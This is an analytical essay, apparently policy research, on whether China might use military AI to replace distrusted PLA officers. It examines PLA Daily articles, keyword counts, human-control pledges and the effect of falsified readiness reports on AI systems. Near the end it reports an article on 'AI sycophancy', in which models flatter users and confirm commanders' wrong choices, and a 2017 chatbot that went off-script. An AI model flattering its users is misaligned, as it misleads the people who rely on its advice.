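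None of these tools would make an officer's decisions for him, and they might save his job. In the earlier invented example where disobedience could lead to a coup, an officer with compliance of 0.9 was worth 0.43 to the ruler, while the machine was worth 0.594. If surveillance raised the officer's compliance to 0.97, his value would rise to about 0.62, and the ruler should keep him. Surveillance could also have the opposite effect if it revealed so much gambling and lying that the ruler gave up on his officers.

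### Wording that would count

A request supports the claim only if an army that trusted its officers would be unlikely to write it. The provisions in this table are invented, and most of them could also have an innocent explanation:

| Provision in a request | What it would suggest | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre command sends orders to missile batteries without the brigade's approval | Software is taking over the brigade's decisions | Minutes count |
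| The local commander cannot cancel or change the software's orders | Leaders fear that he will refuse or evade them | Protection against hackers and accidents |
| The software tells higher headquarters whenever an officer rejects its advice | Leaders doubt his judgment or obedience | Engineers want data to improve the software |
| The software checks readiness reports against data from sensors | Leaders suspect false reports | Routine maintenance |
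| The system carries on if an officer refuses an order | Leaders want to prevent disobedience | Hardly any |

A provision that the system must keep working if an officer is dead or out of contact would be much weaker evidence than the last provision in the table, because any army might want that. The check on readiness reports would be good evidence that the Party distrusts its officers, but not that it is replacing them with machines, because the officer would still make the decisions.

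Suppose an army that distrusted its officers would forbid local commanders to cancel the software's orders with probability 0.10, and an army that trusted them would do so with probability 0.02. Finding that provision in a document should then raise the estimated probability that distrust is a motive from 30 per cent to about 68 per cent. One such document would be much stronger evidence of distrust than a large number of requests for planning software.

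Probasco and colleagues quote no request with a provision like those in the table, but they were not looking for such provisions and quote only a small part of what they collected. A researcher with access to the documents could search them for rules about who may override the software and compare how often different units include them. Distrust would be a likely explanation if such rules were more common in the heavily purged Rocket Force than in other services with equally urgent work.

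## What Chinese military authors say machines should do and people should decide

Procurement requests list what PLA units wanted to buy but seldom include the reasons, while Chinese military authors do give reasons for wanting machines. If obedience were one of them, an author could safely have said so, because a writer can call a drone dependable without criticizing any officer.

### What they praise machines for

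Speed is the most common theme. Writers in PLA Daily (May 2021) compared how long armies had taken to observe a situation, decide and act. They gave about three days for the Gulf War of 1991, three hours for Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes for Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes for Iraq in 2003. They concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). This criticism applies to all commanders, including brilliant and loyal ones.

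Two months later, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong wrote in PLA Daily (2021) that drones are cheap to lose. They put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million and an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, so an air force could lose 41 Predators for the price of one F-22, and no pilot would die. They still expected crewed and uncrewed forces fighting together to remain the most effective combination for a long time, partly because people grasp the rhythm of a war better than machines do.

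Other writers praise machines for their endurance and lack of feeling. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reports praise for humanoid robots that work long hours without sleep, cope with dangerous places and have no emotions to disturb them. The writers list freedom from emotion alongside freedom from sleep and bodily limits, which suggests that they were thinking about stamina and nerves. The praise might also hint at replacing distrusted officers with obedient machines, since pity is an emotion and one reason soldiers refuse to shoot.

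*People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, ran a series teaching sailors about intelligentized warfare, and the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College has translated two of the articles. In one of them, *Dominating the Battlefield*, Zhao and Su (2024) praise intelligent drones that can circle over an area for a long time and strike a target in the few moments it is exposed. They also want small drones to enter places deep in enemy territory where a human raid would be risky and likely to fail.

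Some of Zhao and Su's evidence is weak. They cite a tiny attack robot called "Killer Bee", which they say was displayed at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. It seems to be the fictional drone from *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed there. The article is good evidence of what the navy wanted its sailors to admire, but it isn't a reliable guide to what such machines could do.

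### The nearest they come to obedience

None of these authors praises a machine for being loyal or obedient. Liu Jinjun comes closest, writing on the same PLA Daily page as the comparison of drones and fighters that once people make a decision, "intelligent machines will quickly carry it out as instructed". Liu was discussing how to manage the building-up of the army, and the benefit Liu saw was a shorter wait between a decision and its result. Liu's next example was a machine that prints weapons on the battlefield.

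Liu came closer to expressing distrust when discussing how the armed forces plan. Liu complained that vested interests divide the planning, so projects that serve one goal are scattered among different services. Liu proposed a shared planning platform that would use big data and cloud computing, and wanted simulations to supplement experts' scores, which can be subjective. So at least one PLA author wanted software to correct for people who put their own organization first. But these people are planners competing over budgets in peacetime, and Liu did not suggest taking away anyone's command.

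A PLA Daily article (2023) also called for drones and robotic vehicles to carry out orders fairly autonomously, with the orders coming from crewed aircraft or vehicles rather than headquarters. It described the machine as a "partner" and an extended "arm". A pilot given four such drones would command all four and have more to decide than before.

Zhao and Su's description of intelligent drones fits the substitution claim better. They write that the drones can act "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". They do not say who would grant that authority. If a leader in Beijing did, the captain who launches the drones might have nothing left to decide, but a captain could also grant it. Zhao and Su want drones to work this way because signals to and from the rear take too long.

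They also say that older drones, which follow a fixed program or wait for commands, adapt poorly and can hit only fixed or slow targets. Of the machines in the article, these follow orders most literally, and the authors want to replace them with machines that decide more for themselves. Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, summarizes the article as describing systems that eliminate the need for command and control. That goes too far, because authority given beforehand is still a form of command.

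The PLA openly calls for loyalty to the Party. Metcalf quotes a 2017 slogan that begins "Follow the Party!" and appears in military newspapers, on posters and at bases. He also describes complaints in PLA writing on ethics that young Chinese care too much about individuality, money and their mobile phones to become good soldiers easily. The remedy in these texts is moral and political education rather than robots.

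PLA authors have written thousands of articles, so the absence of praise for AI's obedience in these few is only weak evidence that the leadership doesn't care about obedience. But analysts who say that the PLA itself values AI for its obedience still need to cite a Chinese text that supports the claim, and the passages by Liu, Zhao and Su are not enough.

### Liang and Hong on the right to fire

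In March 2021, PLA Daily asked two writers whether "unmanned" forces would take the leading role in future wars. One of them, Liang, answered that people have always tried to improve their weapons and that intelligent machines are the next step. Liang predicted that machines would eventually do nearly all the fighting and that very few people would die.

Hong replied that people would remain essential in designing the machines, starting the war and commanding the battle, and that they had to control even unmanned fighting. In Metcalf's translation, Hong added that more intelligent weapons require "more high-level commanders". The English could mean more skilful commanders or more senior ones. If Hong meant skilful ones, the sentence contradicts the idea that machines can make up for poor officers, because the machines would make good officers more necessary. If Hong meant senior ones, it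 fits a shift of authority towards headquarters.

Hong also argued on moral grounds that humans must hold the "right to fire", because fighting at a distance makes a war easier to start and weakens people's restraint once they are in it. As evidence, Hong cited the number of civilians American drones had killed. In this argument, a person's reluctance to kill is a safeguard, whereas a ruler afraid of disobedience would consider it a defect. But Hong was writing about American killings, which a PLA author can condemn without risk, and did not invite Chinese officers to judge Chinese orders by their own consciences.

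Liang wants machines because they save lives, while Hong argues that people are needed to control them. Neither writer mentions trust in officers. The editors did not choose between the two views and told readers to work on the open questions.

The other translated *People's Navy* article, *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), contains both views. Zhang expects new kinds of weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". In the next paragraph, Zhang insists that officers, soldiers and ordinary people still determine the outcome of a war, and praises the courage to attempt what seems impossible. An analyst could quote the article to show that the PLA wants to automate command, or that it never will. Zhang's stated aim was to oppose both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can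 do everything.

### Which decisions they would hand over

*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a more precise division of labour between machines and people. The paper, which came out in English in 2022, compares arguments about AI from PLA Daily and similar publications. This shows the range of Chinese opinion, but not how many authors hold each view.

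Yuan Yun and two colleagues, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, proposed in PLA Daily in April 2019 to divide authority by level:

| Level | What AI could do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Select targets and permit attacks, with command authority in air, missile and network defence | Direct command when a task is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in complex conditions |
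| Campaign | Take over part of the planning, the assignment of tasks, the selection of targets and the allocation of resources | The remaining authority |
| Strategy | Assist | Personnel, when to start and stop fighting, weapons that could kill on a large scale, and every final decision |

When seconds matter, this plan would give machines the right to fire, which Hong wanted people to keep. Yuan and colleagues say that people react too slowly to defend against missiles, which suggests that the motive is speed.

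The exception for politically sensitive tasks, which Yuan and colleagues assign to people, is even more informative. If they thought machines more obedient than officers, they should most want to automate these tasks, because disobedience would do the most damage there. They might mean senior people, since a theatre commander or Xi himself could take direct charge of a sensitive attack. In that case officers on the spot would still lose authority, but to their superiors instead of to software.

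Other authors whom Iida discusses expect people and machines to decide together. Xu Chunlei and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the future "command brain" would extend the commander's brain, whereas today's command systems are tools outside it. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that people cannot absorb all the information in a battle. Dong also argued that the vertical chain from high command down to the units would no longer work, which gives little support to a leader hoping to tighten that chain.

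Li Minghai, of the National Defense University, praised machines for speed, precision and freedom from fatigue, and people for creativity, flexibility and initiative. Li therefore wanted people to make the high-level decisions that require some art, and machines to do the calculating. But Li also imagined that advanced neural networks might one day make strategic decisions without people. This is the most radical proposal in Iida's survey, and it would suit Party leaders badly, because the machines would take over decisions that Xi and other leaders now make themselves.

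In a more systematic study, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Pollpeter, the CNA specialist, and his colleague Amanda Kerrigan sorted 52 articles by theme. Chinese writers had published the articles from October 2017 to December 2020. Most of the writers would keep humans in command, especially at the strategic level. This agrees with Yuan's plan and makes Li's machine strategist a minority view.

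Pollpeter and Kerrigan report no article that offered AI as a cure for the "Five Incapables" or other failings of officers. The lack of such articles is harder to explain away than silence about loyalty, because PLA Daily was openly criticizing commanders' competence at the time, and anyone who thought software was the answer could have said so. The sample is small, and such an article may exist elsewhere, but the idea cannot have been a major theme of this writing.

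Machines could still gain authority that most authors want people to keep. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. The same writer compared military AI to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. In this account, no great power dares to fall behind, so each adopts systems it considers risky. The PLA might then hand decisions to machines because it fears the Americans, even if it trusted its officers completely.

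### After ChatGPT

The articles in the CNA survey predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Takagi read roughly 370 articles from the following year, and 132 of them dealt with military AI. He counted 40 on military decision-making, more than on any other use, and 27 on unmanned weapons. Many authors expected AI to help commanders decide faster.

Some authors expected AI's role in decisions to grow in three phases. In the first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model would turn his guidance into reconnaissance and firing plans, and eventually into whole operational plans. In the third, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. This last phase goes further than joint decision-making and comes close to the third link in the substitution claim, that machines do the work of officers. But it is a forecast about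 technology, and nobody in Takagi's account gives distrust of officers as a reason to speed it up.

One author does compare machines with officers when arguing for the last phase. He or she noted that AI had beaten more than 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, and inferred that it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. This claim about competence is weak, because exams have agreed answers and nobody tries to deceive the candidate. It is also about commanders in general, so it isn't a criticism of Chinese ones.

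One author suggested that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war. The author compared this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became better at Go than the earlier AlphaGo by playing against itself, without studying human games. The argument should appeal to the PLA because, if it were true, the PLA's lack of recent war experience would matter much less. But AlphaZero trained using the exact rules of Go, and nobody can write such rules for a war over Taiwan.

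Takagi also found many warnings about unreliable AI, and writers who insisted that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. The same newspaper therefore printed both forecasts of AI-led command and assurances that people would stay in charge. These can be consistent if the assurances are about the next ten years and the forecasts are about a later period. In April 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese military researchers had taken a middle position, writing that AI could in some cases make complex tactical decisions independently.

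### Ethics without the Party

Metcalf looked for Chinese views on the ethics of military AI and found only a handful of authoritative PLA sources. None discussed the Party. He found this striking because the Party is central to PLA writing on military ethics in general, where good conduct means following its guidance. He suggests the authors may have taken the Party's role for granted.

In a 2020 PLA Daily article, Wu and Qiao raised two concerns that would be familiar to any army. They warned that soldiers who spent too long on a virtual battlefield might lose their sense of real values. They also asked who would be responsible if an intelligent weapon malfunctioned, since its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors might all share the blame. Wu and Qiao do not mention Party leaders, but those leaders have reason to care about the second concern. Xi can dismiss a general who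 disobeys, but he may not know whom to dismiss when a weapon fails and the people involved blame one another.

Two scientists at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that the best weapon system for the moment combined people with machines. They wanted to keep the safety and stability of human judgment along with the advantages of automation. Their argument is evidence against the claim that the Party would replace distrusted officers with machines, because they considered human judgment the stable part. But they cited only foreign works, so they may just have been reporting a Western debate.

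Metcalf concludes that the PLA's main difficulty is gaining the benefits of autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. This is a reasonable inference from how the Party treats its army, but it does not appear in his sources on AI ethics. The Chinese authors he read do not write that the Party fears machines because they might disobey. Nor do Chinese authors write that the Party wants machines because they obey, which is the rival view. Metcalf also expects the PLA to adopt fully autonomous weapons once it has solved the problem of control, whatever China says in public.

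### Human control, and by whom

China's public position is that people must control military AI. In a position paper submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, it asked countries to keep AI weapons under human control and make sure people can halt them at any time. The paper's passage on law and ethics, which Metcalf quotes, calls on countries to follow international humanitarian law, reduce civilian casualties and prevent misuse. Metcalf cites a description of documents like this as "more aspirational than actionable", and he thinks they reveal little about the PLA's own views.

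In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is more specific because it names a decision. In China, that decision belongs to the top leadership, so the promise keeps software from taking over Xi's authority. It does not affect a destroyer captain's discretion, and it would allow AI to track the targets or draft the options that Xi chooses from.

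Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Being "involved" also requires less than being in control, since an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

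All these statements require a human but do not specify which one. Suppose a navy stations autonomous boats outside an enemy port, under a local captain. It could arrange control over them in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to the captain's authority |
|---|---|
| The captain approves every shot and can stop the boats | He keeps it |
| Theatre headquarters approves every shot and can stop the boats | It passes to a general |
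| Beijing approves a list of targets beforehand, and the captain can stop the boats | He keeps only a veto |
| Beijing approves the list, and only Beijing can stop the boats | It passes to the Party's leaders |

A Chinese diplomat could truthfully describe all four arrangements as human control, because in each a person sets the task and can halt the machines. The substitution claim is false under the first arrangement. The last would match the claim if Beijing chose it because it distrusted the captain. The statements therefore rule out a machine that nobody controls, which no leader is likely to want anyway, but they don't show whether officers will keep their authority.

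Most of the military authors also don't specify which people should decide. Hong gives the right to fire to "humans", and Yuan and colleagues return sensitive tasks to "humans". Such control might involve very little. At a 2024 air show in Zhuhai, a reporter for Huanqiu visited the stand of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned arms company, and saw plans for swarm warfare that reminded him of a computer strategy game. A person picks the units and the target, and the program organizes the attack. The company's newest launch vehicle carries 48 drones. The person choosing the target could be a lieutenant nearby or a general a thousand miles away.

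In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025), an outside analyst, reads the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions instead of delegating them. If the textbook says this, it would be the best Chinese evidence that the PLA means to move authority upward. But for this point Mayer quotes nothing from the textbook and cites a 2022 work by "Fravel" that is not in his reference list. He also suggests that senior leaders may use AI to monitor operations in detail, which would let them watch subordinate officers without necessarily taking over their decisions.

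Neither government had much reason to name a rank in these statements, because diplomats negotiate over whether a machine might start a war, while each army decides how to divide authority between a captain and his superiors. A PLA regulation on who may approve an autonomous attack and who may cancel it would be better evidence. Of the Chinese passages on machines carrying out orders, only the 2023 passage in PLA Daily clearly identifies who gives the orders, and it names the crew of the aircraft or vehicle fighting alongside the machine.

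## What the PLA's newspaper says about AI and commanders, 2018 to 2026

Individual articles show what PLA authors are allowed to write, but not which views PLA Daily prints most often. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, tried to measure how often the newspaper prints different views. He searched the full text of more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. In work published in August 2026, he concluded that the newspaper gives the substitution claim almost no support, but that Xi appears to be pursuing substitution anyway.

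### How Lim counted

Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander instead of a machine. He looked for phrases such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop", and did not sort the articles by hand or with a trained classifier. He says his figures measure how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, not what each article means.

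Keyword searches make predictable mistakes. An article explaining that the Pentagon keeps a "human in the loop" might count as an affirmation even if its author had no opinion about Chinese commanders, and so might an article predicting that such control will soon be too slow. Yuan Yun and colleagues' 2019 plan could also count because it keeps every final strategic decision for people, although it would take some decisions away from officers by letting AI permit attacks in missile defence. The search found only 198 affirmations in 2018 and 2025 together, so a researcher could read them all in a few days and find out how many are genuine.

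For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed a little over 100 articles from 16 newspapers and academic journals, along with public statements by senior PLA officers. Researchers can use a review like this to distinguish an article's own recommendations from its summaries of other people's, but not to measure a trend over eight years. They found that the PLA wants AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. It hopes to do this by integrating AI across the force, combining information from different domains, getting machines to work together and transmitting data better. None of these four improvements addresses leaders' distrust of officers.

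### How fast the message grew

Articles affirming the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the newspaper was also printing far more about AI. The last two columns of this table are Lim's counts divided by the number of articles that mention AI.

| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Share of AI articles, 2018 | Share of AI articles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
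| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold | 100% | 100% |
| Link AI to command | Not given | Not given | Roughly 3-fold | Unknown | Unknown |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Link AI to the quality of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold | 0.9% | 3.1% |

Articles on AI and command are the best base for comparison, because an author describing a new drone engine has no reason to mention who makes the final decision. If these articles exactly tripled, the share affirming the commander's authority rose by only about 13 per cent. Six more affirmations in 2018 would have eliminated that increase. Lim does not give the number of articles on AI and command, so it is unclear whether the share is a tenth or a half.

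Lim writes that the more the paper covers intelligent warfare, the more often it insists that a human make the final decision. The total number of such statements did rise, but mostly because the paper published more on the subject. The pattern looks more like a standard phrase that writers add whenever they discuss AI and command than like a campaign against a new threat. If PLA editors had become alarmed that Xi meant to replace commanders, the share of these articles that say this should have jumped after the current purges began in 2023. Yearly shares would show whether it did.

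### "Almost no support"

Lim's first conclusion fits most of what the newspaper prints. In 2018 one author called people the "leading factor" in war, and in 2025 another wrote that only a human commander can bear its risks and responsibility. In these articles, AI's role is to process information and draft options. Foreign reporters have covered this message, for example in the South China Morning Post's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

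But Lim goes too far in writing that the newspaper insists on the commander's final authority "whenever" it discusses who should have it. PLA Daily published Yuan and colleagues' plan, as well as articles in 2023 in which, Takagi reports, some authors expected AI to dominate decisions eventually. Lim does not count articles that forecast or recommend decisions by machines, so his figures can't show by how much affirmations of the commander's authority outnumber them.

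His corpus also leaves out the military journals. In the summer of 2026, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* that the PLA should use AI to automate decisions in real time. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, described his article and another in the same journal that proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans. So a general can recommend automated decisions in a leading PLA journal. In InternetUA's account, neither article gives distrust of officers as a reason.

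Lim also found that PLA Daily defends human command in operational terms, such as the needs of the battlefield, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. He warns against making too much of this ratio, because professional duty and Party control overlap in the PLA. The search terms are another reason for caution, since nearly every article about command will contain words like "commander" and "battlefield", which a keyword search counts as operational language.

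An argument can also be political without mentioning the Party. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that many Chinese writers on the subject seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teachings that people are the decisive factor in war. An author who calls people the "leading factor" may be repeating that doctrine instead of giving a professional opinion about software.

### What an editor could not print

Lim writes that when the newspaper omits something, the omission is evidence of what the PLA permits itself to say, not proof that nobody there has noticed it. He applies this sensible rule carefully to the problem of false reports, but it applies equally to the substitution claim.

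PLA Daily's readers are mainly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, according to *PLA Daily translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The newspaper would hardly announce a plan to replace distrusted officers, since officers who read about it could begin to obstruct it before the machines were ready.

PLA Daily openly criticizes officers' competence, so the omission is stronger evidence against a plan to make up for incompetent officers than against a plan aimed at disloyal ones. Suppose the idea of making up for incompetent officers would have a 50 per cent chance of appearing in the newspaper if there were such a plan, and a 10 per cent chance if there were not. Someone who gave the plan a 30 per cent chance and then found no trace of it would lower that to about 19 per cent. For a plan aimed at disloyal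 officers, the two chances might be 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and finding nothing would lower the estimate only from 30 to about 29 per cent.

Lim's argument doesn't rest only on silence, however. The affirmations are official statements that a person must make the final decision, which contradicts the idea that a machine should. But they don't specify which person, so authority could still pass from a colonel to a general or to Xi. They also don't rule out a secret plan, because editors might print more reassurance if they knew that officers were worried about losing their jobs to machines.

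Lim also suggests that defending the commander's authority can be a way of defending the officer corps against both algorithms and politicians. If so, some of the 153 articles in 2025 are part of a quiet argument with somebody in the PLA who takes the opposite view seriously. But the share of affirmations has stayed nearly constant, which gives little sign that the argument has intensified.

### What Lim knows about Xi's motive

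Lim is less certain of his second conclusion in some places than in others. He writes "suppose Xi proceeds anyway" and says AI "may ultimately be Xi's wager", but elsewhere he states without qualification that the purges and the embrace of AI are "two expressions of a single problem", namely how Xi keeps control of an army whose competence he does not fully trust.

Most of Lim's case rests on timing. Xi removed experienced commanders while the PLA was investing heavily in AI, and Lim infers that AI is meant to make up for their loss. But Lim's own search found 967 articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems in 2018, five years before the current wave of purges began. The PLA would probably be buying much of the same software even if Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were still in office.

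Lim also cites the Foreign Affairs article by Probasco and colleagues, but they suggested that Chinese leaders might be tempted to replace officers with machines and quoted none who had given in to that temptation.

Lim also points to the empty posts. When he wrote, nobody had replaced Liu as chief of the Joint Staff Department, a job that was last vacant during the Cultural Revolution. By one estimate he cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts had permanent holders. Xi could refill the Central Military Commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Lim thinks Xi either accepts a less capable army in exchange for loyalty or regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial, since he can run operations through his personal staff.

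Events since August partly bear this out. The Central Committee met in October and still left the commission with two members. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), relaying a report in The Diplomat, says the leadership had not called the meeting to make appointments, so this was not quite a refusal to fill the seats. Xi has been filling lower posts. Lim counted only two theatre commands led by a full general, but by November observers had identified new theatre chiefs, whom The Star describes as responsible for joint combat readiness. A leader who meant to hand joint operations to software might still need such people for a while, but their appointment hardly supports Lim's theory.

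The vacancies at the top also have an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported that Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University told a panel in Taiwan in October that Beijing was not short of candidates. He argued that leaving the seats empty turned the commission from a collective body into one where the chairman decides alone. This resembles the second of Lim's two explanations. If it is right, Xi wants fewer rivals on the commission, and AI would not change that.

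The purges also may not reflect distrust of commanders in general. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal about Chinese politics, examines the purged officers' careers and finds more support for the view that most purges are meant to clean up the parts of the PLA most prone to corruption, so that it will be ready for combat by 2027. But the article adds that the purges have probably delayed this goal, because less experienced officers now fill some key positions and others are vacant. The PLA might therefore buy planning software to make up for a shortage of officers, even if Xi did not prefer machines.

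Xi's own statements don't settle whether the Party would replace distrusted officers with machines. On 17 July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Two weeks later he told the Politburo that the PLA should make more use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi called combat capability the test of military modernization, but reports nothing about unreliable officers. Xi would be unlikely to mention them in a published speech whatever he intended, so his silence is no stronger evidence than the newspaper's.

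Technology could also tighten control over officers without replacing them. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that PLA analysts know broken communications could cripple centralized command. Their solution seems to be giving higher-level officers a better view of the battlefield rather than delegating more.

Lim's account has another difficulty. He writes that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, somebody is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position. But the newspaper of Xi's own commission has been printing, about three times a week, that people must make the final decision. Xi may agree with that message, or he may see no harm in reassuring officers whose authority he intends to reduce. Lim shows that Xi has had the opportunity, and perhaps the need, to replace commanders with machines, but has no direct evidence that Xi decided to do it.

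### False reports and what machines learn from them

Lim's argument about data doesn't depend on Xi's motive. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear are afraid to send bad news upward, so they report that their units are ready when they are not. The PLA then feeds these reports into AI systems, which treat them as facts. Two other writers whom Lim discusses had made the first part of this argument. Rob Pierce predicted scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye argued that officers had stopped passing on honest assessments. In both accounts, the false reports mislead Xi. Lim adds that they also distort the output of the software that is supposed to correct for human error.

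In a hypothetical example, two brigades each practise a landing 100 times. The first succeeds 70 times and reports this truthfully. The second succeeds 60 times, but its frightened officers report half of their 40 failures as successes. Software trained on these reports would give the second brigade an 80 per cent chance of success and recommend it over the first. If the officers kept lying at the same rate, data from another thousand exercises would only lead the software to assign more confidence to the same wrong estimate.

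If both brigades hid half their failures, the software would rate them at 85 and 80 per cent. It would choose the right brigade, which it fails to do when the brigades lie unevenly, but it would greatly overestimate the landing's chance of success. That error could persuade a leader to start a war he would probably lose.

A human general who read the same reports might also be fooled, so the example does not show that the software is worse. But he may know which brigade commander exaggerates, and he can go and watch an exercise. Software could learn to discount a brigade's reports only if somebody gave it the true results, which the officers are hiding. If Xi has removed the generals who knew whom to believe, the software may have nobody to correct it.

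Lim does not show that any PLA system has learned from false reports. The current purges cannot be the only cause of the lying, since PLA Daily was already complaining about falsified training scores in 2022. Fear might even make some officers more honest. The disciplinary rules of late 2025 prohibit fabricated results, so an officer must now weigh whether a bad score or a fake one is more likely to end his career. If inspectors check the scores against recordings, he may decide to tell the truth. Lim's argument is strongest for claims that are hard to check, such as a commander's judgment that his troops are ready to fight.

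### Reports and sensors

Lim applies the argument mainly to decision-support systems that use readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records, because officers and clerks write those. Systems for targeting, recognizing objects in images or tracking submarines learn mainly from sensor data, so inflated readiness reports affect them less.

Sensor-fed systems also have data problems. The PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs to train military AI, including classified imagery, according to The Decoder. A single system may also depend on both sensor data and officers' reports. For example, software that chose among missile batteries might find the target by satellite but rely on officers to report how many missiles worked.

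Lim points out that the exposed systems are the ones a leader would most want in place of a command layer he distrusts. A leader who followed this reasoning might automate weapons before headquarters, because a drone can detect its target with its own sensors, while planning software depends on what officers report. He would be responding to distrust without having software take over a general's decisions.

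### What PLA authors write about bad data

PLA authors take data problems seriously. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, with 9 in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The number of articles on data quality grew more than three times as fast as the number on AI, so this worry intensified, unlike the insistence on the commander's authority. One author warned that skewed training data could make a model waste fire on secondary targets. Others described systems trained on narrow data that score well in tests but have little real ability.

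This trend is relevant to whether China's leaders consider machines more dependable than officers, though it doesn't show what Xi thinks. PLA Daily gave officers who read it many more reasons to doubt a machine's training in 2025 than in 2018.

Articles mentioning data fabrication also increased, from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, eight times the earlier rate. The numbers are so small that publicity for the new disciplinary rules could explain much of the increase. Terms for false or concealed reporting are more common, appearing in 50 to 70 articles a year.

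Yet Lim found no article connecting officers' political reasons for lying with the data that military AI uses. His searches, which used several combinations of terms, returned only articles about fraud in civilian statistics, enemies who tamper with data, and technical flaws in datasets. He describes this as an absence across roughly 57,000 articles, but most of those had no occasion to make the connection. The more relevant number is the "well over a hundred" that discuss AI and data integrity together. The absence is still notable in a group that size, but much less surprising.

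Lim suggests that PLA authors may not have noticed the connection, or may know they can't publish it. He says open sources can't settle which explanation is true, and he rests his argument on the second. Even then, he thinks the silence does harm, because officers can't debate the problem in print, circulate a remedy or train against it. This is reasonable, but armies also have classified reports and closed meetings. An engineer may well work out why his program keeps predicting victories that don't happen and, if he isn't afraid to, tell his superior privately.

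One PLA Daily article came close to the forbidden subject. It warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The article called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, because a flattering system could confirm a choice the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article blamed training methods and user feedback. It blamed neither the purges nor officers who flatter their superiors, so Lim's finding stands. But a leader who turned to AI because his generals told him only what he wanted to hear might get the same flattery from the software.

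### Replies and later articles

No detailed rebuttal of Lim seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Runway, the Royal Australian Air Force website, recommends his article and summarizes it as arguing that China increasingly relies on AI to compensate for weakened command structures. It also recommends studying the PLA's insistence on human command, but the headline summary mentions only the reliance on AI, for which Lim has less evidence.

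PLA Daily has kept to its position since his data ended in June. On 3 December it published an article saying that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war and that people bear the ultimate responsibility. A month earlier, another PLA Daily article had warned that intelligent technology does not remove uncertainty from command but hides it in every link of the chain.

An 18 October article in PLA Daily is harder to reconcile with the substitution claim. It called for "flexible command", including "dynamic authorization", which would presumably let subordinates decide more for themselves when the situation requires it. But it also made centralized, unified command a precondition, so the headquarters that gave a battalion commander this authority could quickly withdraw it.

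## The 2017 chatbots and the question of whether AI obeys

In the summer of 2017, a user of the Chinese messaging app QQ asked a chatbot called BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, and it answered "No". Tencent, which runs QQ, took the bot offline around the start of August. The incident was minor, but it bears on the second link in the substitution claim, that leaders consider machines more dependable than officers. BabyQ had no career, family or faction to protect, yet it produced an answer that hardly any officer would dare to give.

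### What the chatbots said

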